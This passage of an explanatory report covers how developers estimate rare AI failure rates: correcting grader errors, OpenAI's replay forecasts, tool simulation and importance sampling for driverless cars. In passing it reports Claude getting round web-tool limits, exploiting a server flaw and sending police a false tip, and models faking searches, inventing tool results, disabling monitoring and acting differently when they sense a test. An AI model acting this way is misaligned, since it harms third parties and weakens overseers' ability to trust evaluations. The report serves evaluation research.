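In the example, this gives (0.00014 − 0.0001)/(0.8 − 0.0001), which is 0.00005, or 5 per 100,000. The correction recovers the true rate because the example supplies the exact values of t and f. In practice, a developer has to estimate them, and when failures are rare, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If f is really 5 per 100,000 instead of 10, the true rate is about 11 per 100,000. If f is 14, the true rate is zero. If the developer overestimates f at 20, the formula gives a negative rate.

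Estimating f, the rate at which the grader flags good turns, accurately requires checking a very large number of them. Suppose reviewers run the grader on 10,000 turns they know to be good, and it flags one. The 95% confidence interval for f is about 0.25 to 56 per 100,000. If f is at the low end, the corrected failure rate is about 17 per 100,000, but the corrected rate falls below zero well before f reaches the high end. To estimate f to within 10%, the reviewers would need about 3.8 million good turns, and the corrected failure rate would still be uncertain by about 25%.

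Chance variation in the number of flags adds to the uncertainty. With 100,000 turns and 14 expected flags, the standard deviation is 3.7 flags. After the correction, this becomes 4.7 failures per 100,000 turns, almost as large as the rate itself. A larger sample reduces this error but not the error from a wrong value of f.

Developers don't need to know f if people check every flag. In a million turns, the grader in the example raises about 140 flags, and reviewers who make no mistakes will confirm 40. Dividing 40 by t, which is 0.8 here, gives the correct total of 50 failures. But developers still need to know t, which depends on how many failures the grader missed. In the example, it missed about 10 in the 999,860 turns it didn't flag. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those turns have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300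 missed failures per million turns, six times the true total. Developers could instead estimate t by inserting known failures into the logs and counting how many the grader catches, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

False flags also make improvements look smaller. Suppose an update halves the true failure rate from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000, and the grader stays the same. The measured rate falls only from 14 to 12, a drop of 14%. The absolute difference is more reliable because the false flags cancel out in the subtraction. Dividing the drop of 2 by 0.8, the share of true failures the grader catches, gives the correct reduction of 2.5 per 100,000, provided the new model's good replies set off the grader as often as the old model's did.

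These problems could affect both developers' figures. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for false flags. If its grader wrongly flagged 1 message in 20,000, half of the 0.01% of messages flagged for signs of psychosis or mania would be errors.

Sharma and colleagues checked their graders against human labels. The screening model kept almost 90% of conversations with moderate or severe potential, or with a related risk factor such as a vulnerable user. If it also kept 90% of conversations that left users with distorted beliefs, the true rate would be 0.053% rather than the reported 0.048%. That is above the published 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%, which covers only chance variation in the sample.

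They also report that more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. But rating a moderate case as severe counts as being within one level, so the model could reach this level of agreement and still overcount severe cases. If it made that error in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, it would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate of severe reality distortion, about two thirds of the reported rate.

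In an earlier study of how people use Claude, Anthropic compared its model's ratings with human ratings on conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback. If users tend to share unusual conversations, the error rates measured on them will be wrong for the rest of the traffic. It may be hard to measure error rates much more accurately without reading more private conversations.

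### Failures that nobody was looking for

A grader can only count the kinds of failure it was set up to detect. User complaints don't reliably reveal the others, because people may like a reply that harms them. In the feedback that Sharma and colleagues examined, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Even a deliberate search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's search for break-ins did. Its first scan, of the 141,000 transcripts, left out a set in which the AI also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. One of the missing transcripts contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. For the wider search, software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed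 them. On 9 September, Anthropic reported finding no further cases as severe as the four it knew about.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other actions Claude had taken on real websites. Claude had exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, so they don't contradict the September result. They came from tests and internal work, so they don't show how often Claude fails in public use.

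The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It sent a message through the tip form claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026), but the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

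An advantage of random sampling is that a random choice of web pages led to this failure without anyone trying to cause it, and a red team might never have thought to look for it. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A grader that checked only for violations of those instructions could easily have passed the transcript.

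The police also had a record of the tip, but they found it in the website's files only after Anthropic told them about it in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the October report in tests. This is good evidence that the tools can stop those actions, but Anthropic already knew what the actions looked like.

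## Replaying real conversations through a model before release

Developers can measure a model's failure rate from logs only after users have encountered the failures. To estimate this rate before release, OpenAI takes conversations that people had with its current model, deletes the last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Graders then count how many of the new replies break the rules. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and the main evidence on how well it works is a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI. Three of them published a forerunner, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, in December 2025. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of the forerunner's categories of misaligned behaviour.

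### From old conversations to a forecast

Testers draw user messages at random from recent traffic and cut off each conversation right after the chosen message. The candidate model then answers that message in a setting as close as possible to the real product. If someone spent six messages on a tax return and then asked for the total, the candidate sees all of that, including the old model's earlier answers, and writes only the reply with the total.

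In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the testers' list. The testers add any it finds, finalize a grading prompt for each category, and use the share of flagged replies as their forecast. If the developer releases the model, the testers run the same graders on its real traffic and publish how close the forecast came.

In the notation of the first section, the forecast estimates Σ P_old(x) q_new(x), where P_old is the distribution of inputs to the old model and q_new(x) is the new model's probability of failing on input x. The failure rate after release will be Σ P_new(x) q_new(x), where P_new is the distribution of inputs to the new model. If the replay is faithful, the forecast can be wrong only by chance or because people send different inputs after release.

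The replay tests only one reply from the new model, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. It can therefore miss harm that the new model would build up over many turns, as happened with Claude in the persecution narratives. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding several kinds of traffic for privacy and technical reasons. About 700,000 are from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty and effort, such as inventing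 a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### Forecasts registered in advance

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules before looking at GPT-5.4's real failure rates, so that they could not adjust either to fit the results. They compared replay with two other forecasting methods. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The other used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. That set covers nine of the 20 categories.

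They had to convert the failure rate on hard prompts into a forecast of the rate in use. For each category, they plotted the logarithm of the rate in use against the logarithm of the rate on hard prompts for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then fitted a straight line to the points and used it to predict the rate in use for GPT-5.4. Three points are a shaky basis for a forecast, so this baseline may understate how well hard prompts can predict the rate in use.

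If N real replies include K failures in some category, a forecast rate p gets the score

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The score is lower when the forecast gives the observed count a higher probability. A twofold error raises the score about 100 times as much in a category with 300 failures per 100,000 replies as in one with 3, so the average depends mostly on the common categories.

Williams and colleagues tested whether luck could explain why replay's average score was better than a rival forecast's. They took the difference between the two scores in each category. If neither forecast were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. They therefore flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average favoured replay at least as much as the observed average did. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and a p-value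 of 0.047 means that 24 of them favoured replay that much.

They ran this test on three versions of the forecast.

| Version of the forecast | Replay against "no change" | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
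| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Between March and April, the team made the replay more like the real product. This was legitimate because nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, but it means the forecast with the best results didn't exist when OpenAI released the model.

The last row corrects two mistakes. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look much worse than it was. Correcting that number accounts for nearly all of the shift from p = 0.20 to p = 0.66. The other mistake was in the Challenging Prompts estimates, which became more accurate once it was corrected. Both mistakes had made replay look better by comparison. Williams and colleagues disclosed both, and they say the final advantage over Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory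 because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

The only forecast made before release, then, beat neither rival by a statistically significant margin.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

Replay did better at predicting the direction of large changes. The nine categories and three model changes (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4) give 27 cases in which both methods made a prediction. The rows below that exclude extremism come from a recount of the published cases.

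| Cases | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Rate changed less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Changed at least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All cases, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Extremism matters so much because all four models passed every extremism prompt in the hard set. The set therefore predicted a tie each time, which counted as an error. This is a weakness of fixed sets, since a set that every model passes can't show that a new model is worse. But these ties account for three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong. The extremism rates are also uncertain, because GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 is only about four failures in 200,000 conversations.

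Eighteen of the 27 cases are retrospective. The other nine come from GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts made blind to the outcomes, and each method got seven of those right.

A release team also can't pick out the large changes in advance, because it learns which rates changed only after release. The result is still useful, since the team most needs to know about large increases. But the team can't use it to judge how far to trust a forecast that a rate is about to change.

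For GPT-5.4, replay forecast that rates in eight of the 20 categories would change at least 1.5-fold from those measured for GPT-5.2. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of the eight and in the opposite direction in the other three.

### How close the forecast rates came

These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
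|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that problems with tool results would triple, which the "no change" assumption cannot predict. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay forecast that this would nearly vanish, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

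OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates would have worked about as well as replay. The published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories give a median error of about 1.5-fold for either forecast, and correlations of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for "no change". Some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that gets the order roughly right will have a high correlation.

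Replay had a smaller error than predicting "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Dividing the categories this way almost automatically favors replay in the first group and "no change" in the second, because the error of a "no change" prediction is the size of the change. Still, the comparison suggests that replay can give warning when two models behave differently, though it adds little when they behave alike.

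### Separating a poor replay from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't run the model as the real product does, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed its own conversations through it. This removed the difference in traffic, so any remaining gap between the replayed and real rates came from the replay environment (or from chance). They also compared GPT-5.4's replayed rates on its own conversations with its replayed rates on GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and environment were the same in both, so that gap came from the traffic.

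The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (replay on new traffic / real rate) × (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic).

A fairly accurate forecast can contain two larger errors that partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, replay on the new traffic gives 10, and replay on the old traffic gives 15, which is the forecast. The environment halves the rate and the old traffic raises it by half, so the forecast is 25% too low.

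For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay, even though they can't control what users will ask.

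The traffic error might be larger in other circumstances. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, and the conversations in the study were only weeks apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's abilities jumped suddenly. For example, if a new model can book flights, none of the old conversations will show what happens when people ask it to.

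They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although very large changes were more common between models. Changes to the system prompt during a deployment may explain part of the weekly variation. They drew conversations from a long period, and think using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Finding failures nobody had listed

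Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release, and their audit of the replies found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release by running a replay. The old conversations didn't need to contain any calculator hacking, because the new model produced it when it answered them. But this is a single case of a fairly common failure, and the researchers already knew about it.

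For GPT-5.4, they registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. The threshold follows from the sample size of 700,000 replies, in which a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

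The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of behaviour. This result supports the prediction only if the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times. Williams and colleagues assumed it does, and the calculator-hacking case is the only direct evidence they offer for the audit's sensitivity.

### Old failures are not a red team

Challenging Prompts are a fixed set, so nobody reads the new model's refusals and tries again, as a skilled red team would.

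The study compares replay with a list of past failures as a way to forecast failure rates in use, but it doesn't compare replay with adaptive red teaming. That would require running both methods on the same candidate model with a similar budget, then checking which of the failures found after release each had caught. OpenAI presents replay as a complement to red teaming, and nothing in the study suggests it could replace red teaming.

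### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Another possible advantage of replay is that its prompts don't look like a test. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will seem safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations it thinks are real and 0.5% of those it thinks are tests. A test that it recognises 99% of the time would measure a failure rate of about 0.5%. A model can also seem less safe than it is, if it acts carelessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

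*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also had monitors check GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

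| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

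The first column measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about tests while it worked. In the ability tests, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test, although the copy recognised nearly all of them as tests. The 26.8% for scheming comes mostly from one test, on sabotaging safety research, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 44%. In many of the other scheming tests, the rate was zero. The claim that replay looks like real use has better support than any single figure for how obvious traditional tests are.

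### Simulating the tools a coding agent uses

Replay is harder when the model takes actions instead of only writing text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services. The files have usually changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

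Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, the simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex, chosen from those for which they still had the complete state of the code.

The simulator works better with more information. It can look up what happened in the original task, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any error message. It has a copy of the code from that time and can actually run many commands in it. It can also search a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read from network services without changing anything.

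To check the realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, which should have made them easier to tell apart.

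Simulated and real tool results may still differ even when a judge can't tell them apart. The simulator was GPT-5.4, and the team had used agents to tune the simulator's and judge's prompts over eight rounds. Looking up the original task also helps less when the new model takes a different route, which is when a new kind of failure seems most likely. Comparing failure rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

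### Later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method, but its later forecasts have been hard to check. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through it and warned that both the traffic and its own processing could change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the replay software had changed too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. A developer that wants its forecasts checked has to keep the old software running, or at least save enough of it to repeat the measurement.

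OpenAI changed its forecasting method for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. It replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and the new model and compared the two replayed rates, which removes any bias that affects both models equally. In the earlier study, for example, replay put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000, when the real rate was 56.0. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, a large fall from the real GPT-5.2 rate but almost no change from the replayed one. The second comparison was closer to the actual change, a slight rise to 63.4.

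The new comparison found two statistically significant changes in disallowed content. Sexual content that broke the rules rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for testing many categories. At that threshold, ten categories with no real change would produce about one false alarm on average.

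OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 to measure the quality of the simulation. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Because the traffic was the same, these figures exclude any error from changes in how people use the model. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. After the 21-fold underestimate for GPT-5.4, that result is reassuring only if the improved software reproduces calculator hacking in models that do it.

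The coding replay was more clearly successful. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unapproved actions, such as deleting data or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff used the new model inside OpenAI, monitoring showed increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were closer to the new model's real use than tasks from the old model alone would have been.

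The same method gave the opposite result for GPT-6 Astra. On the 54,218 coding tasks mentioned in the first section, OpenAI counted 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but two other results in the system card make it harder to interpret.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The replay therefore seems to have looked less like real work to the newer model. OpenAI gives more weight to its realism check, partly because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. In that check, a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also found that Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, but these may include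 tasks where Astra suspected a test and didn't say so in its reasoning.

The monitor that assigned the flags also relied on the models' written reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor were half as likely to catch a severe action by Astra as one by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra would get half as many flags even if the two models behaved equally badly. Astra also behaved better overall in OpenAI's other alignment evaluations, so the improvement may well be real, but its size can't be determined from the number of flags alone.

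No outside replication had turned up by early December 2026. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used public conversations instead and got larger errors. The nearest work from another company is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before customers use them. Batches of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank replaces any tool that could change a customer's records with an imitation, so the simulation can't show what would happen in the systems behind those tools. It uses the results to decide what to fix, and relies on tests with real customers to decide whether to deploy.

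## Weighting adversarial cases back to real use in driving and image recognition

A replay contains each kind of conversation about as often as users have it, so a failure that occurs once in ten million replies will almost never show up. With importance sampling, testers run risky cases far more often than they occur, then give each result a smaller weight to compensate. Much of this work is on driverless cars, because serious crashes are rare and computers can simulate traffic.

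The usage-weighted failure rate is F = Σ P(x) q(x). Suppose the tester draws inputs not from P, their distribution in use, but from a different distribution, Q. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

F = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × q(x).

To estimate F, the tester draws inputs from Q, counts each failure as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, and divides the total by the number of tests.

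Suppose that on 1 trip in 10,000 another driver cuts in sharply ahead of a driverless car. The car crashes on 2% of those trips and on 1 in 10 million of the others, for an overall rate of 2.1 crashes per million trips. A tester simulates 10,000 trips and adds a cut-in to half of them.

| Kind of trip | Share of real trips | Share of test trips | Weight of one crash | Expected crashes in the test |
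|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cut-in | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Without | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 0.0005 |

If 100 of 10,000 trips end in a crash and each crash has a weight of 0.0002, the estimated crash rate is 2 per million trips. A tester who sampled trips as they occur in real use would need about 48 million of them to see 100 crashes.

The saving applies only to cut-ins. For trips without a cut-in, the test provides no more evidence than 5,000 ordinary trips would. By the rule of three, 5,000 trips without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as 600 per million. Testers can therefore trust the estimate of 2 per million only if they have other reasons to believe that trips without a cut-in are very safe.

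### Two ways to get the wrong answer

The weighted estimate is too low if Q leaves out a situation in which failures occur. Suppose 1 trip in 10,000 meets a closed construction lane, and the car also crashes on 5% of those trips. This adds 5 crashes per million trips and brings the true rate to 7.1 per million. If the simulator contains no construction, the estimate stays at about 2 per million however many trips the tester runs, and nothing in the results looks wrong.

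The estimate is also wrong if P is wrong. If cut-ins really happen on 3 trips in 10,000, the car crashes about three times as often as the tester thinks. The test can't reveal this, because the tester decided how many cut-ins to include. The frequency of cut-ins in real traffic has to come from another source, such as recordings of people driving.

### How far a car would have to drive

The usual argument for such methods is that driving alone takes too long. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, asked how many miles a fleet would need to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The formula is the one for any clean test, with a mile as the trial. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death, and C is the confidence required, the number of clean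 miles is

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

With a confidence level C of 95% and a per-mile reliability R of 0.9999999891, the required distance without a failure, n, is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and cause about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injury rates are much easier to study. There are 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher.

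Lorenzo Strigini defended the RAND argument in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini's work with Littlewood on flight software used the same kind of reasoning. He thinks the conclusion is right if miles without an accident are the only evidence, but points out that the argument assumes the car and how people use it stay the same. A developer who updates the software every few weeks never accumulates 275 million miles on one version.

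### Adversarial drivers in ordinary traffic

Engineers at the University of Michigan tried to get the same information from far fewer miles by adding dangerous manoeuvres to otherwise normal simulated traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) started from recordings of people driving on highways in daylight and on dry roads, with about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. (This is a different Feng from the one who forecast attack success rates.)

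For each arrangement of nearby cars, the researchers counted how often drivers took each of 33 possible actions, which were changing lane and braking or accelerating by a given amount. Simulated drivers then chose actions at random with those frequencies. P, the probability of a stretch of traffic, is therefore the probability of its starting positions times the probabilities of all the actions in it.

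To build Q, the software scores every action that each nearby car could take, once a second, by multiplying the action's natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash. Estimating that chance requires guessing how the tested car will react, so Feng and colleagues used standard driving models as a stand-in for it. The car with the highest total score becomes the adversary, and all the others drive normally. The adversary still acts naturally some of the time, and otherwise it picks each action with probability proportional to its score.

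Suppose a driver in the adversary's position would naturally cut in 0.1% of the time, and the test makes it happen 50% of the time. A crash that follows one cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. A crash that took two such cut-ins has a weight of 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.000004. The weighted rate is right on average if every action possible under P is also possible under Q, which holds here because the adversary sometimes acts naturally.

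The test alters fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car, which keeps the weights from varying too widely. Suppose a test altered 100 actions, and each was equally likely to multiply the test's weight by 0.5 or 1.5. The average total weight would be 1, but a typical one would be 0.75⁵⁰, less than a millionth. The estimate would depend almost entirely on a few very rare tests with enormous weights. With two altered actions, the total weight ranges from 0.25 to 2.25. Feng and colleagues could leave most of the traffic alone because most crashes involve only one or two vehicles over a short time.

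The tests used two simulated cars, one that follows standard driving rules and one that learned to drive by trial and error. About 1 in 22 of the second car's 400-metre tests ended in a crash. After weighting, its crash rate was one per 1.54 million miles, or about 1 in 6 million tests. The weighted rates for five kinds of crash matched those from simulated normal traffic, within the precision of the tests.

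In 2023 the same group published *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues). In this work, a neural network learns how often the adversary should make its dangerous move. They also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

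| Study and setting | Normal traffic | With adversarial moves | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rule-following car, simulated highway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500-fold |
| 2021, trained car, simulated highway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000-fold |
| 2023, simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| 2023, simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| 2023, real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
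| 2023, real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

These savings depend on the mixture of natural and adversarial behaviour in the tests. When the 2021 team repeated its tests with different mixtures, the average saving ranged from 240- to 390-fold for the rule-following car and from 15,000- to 62,000-fold for the trained one.

An experiment in the 2023 study shows how Q can go wrong. Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for making the estimate less variable. When it learned only from traffic it generated itself, the estimated crash rate was too low. Its training data left out any crash that its own traffic didn't produce, and it could reduce the variation by steering away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. The researchers fixed this by collecting the training data from a separate, unchanging policy that made the dangerous move 1% of the time. The estimate then matched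 the rate in normal simulated traffic.

That match is good evidence that the weighting works, but weaker evidence about real roads, because both rates come from the same model of traffic. In the 2021 study, an action that never appeared in the recordings has a probability of zero, so the adversary never tries it. The team checked the model's speeds and gaps between cars against those in the recordings, but the weights depend on rare manoeuvres, for which there is the least data.

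The track tests used a real car but even simpler traffic. The virtual drivers followed a simplified behaviour model, and the car received the other vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them with its cameras. The tests could therefore reveal bad decisions about other vehicles but not failures to see them. The very large savings apply to crashes in that artificial traffic.

### A good average and a closed lane

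Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven far enough to measure its rate of injury crashes directly. In September 2026 it announced "841 fewer injury-causing crashes" than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the comparison covers 271 million driverless miles. The two crash figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo over that distance, against about 1,026 for human drivers.

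Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison. But an independent study also found a large difference, with Waymo having 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reported the study in July 2026.

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't complete their test, which also requires that nobody died and that the cars and their routes stayed the same throughout.

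On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. The department called the situation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California (listed in Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

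The crash statistics and the suspension are compatible, because a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody doesn't add to the number of injury crashes. Even ten extra injury crashes in construction zones would have lowered Waymo's advantage only from 82% to 81%. The road workers in those zones face a much higher risk than the average, because they are there every time a car drives in.

Testers may well have failed to foresee this situation at first, but by November it was familiar. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and Technopolis News reports that the incursions continued despite the company's corrective steps. Testers can check whether a fix works for a known situation by running thousands of versions of it, even if they don't know how often it occurs. They need that frequency only to work out how much the fix improves the overall crash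 rate.

Importance sampling would have revealed the problem only if someone had put construction closures into the simulator. The 2023 Michigan study varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left out temporary changes to the road. Feng and colleagues think they could add other kinds of conditions by collecting more data.

### Dividing images into cells

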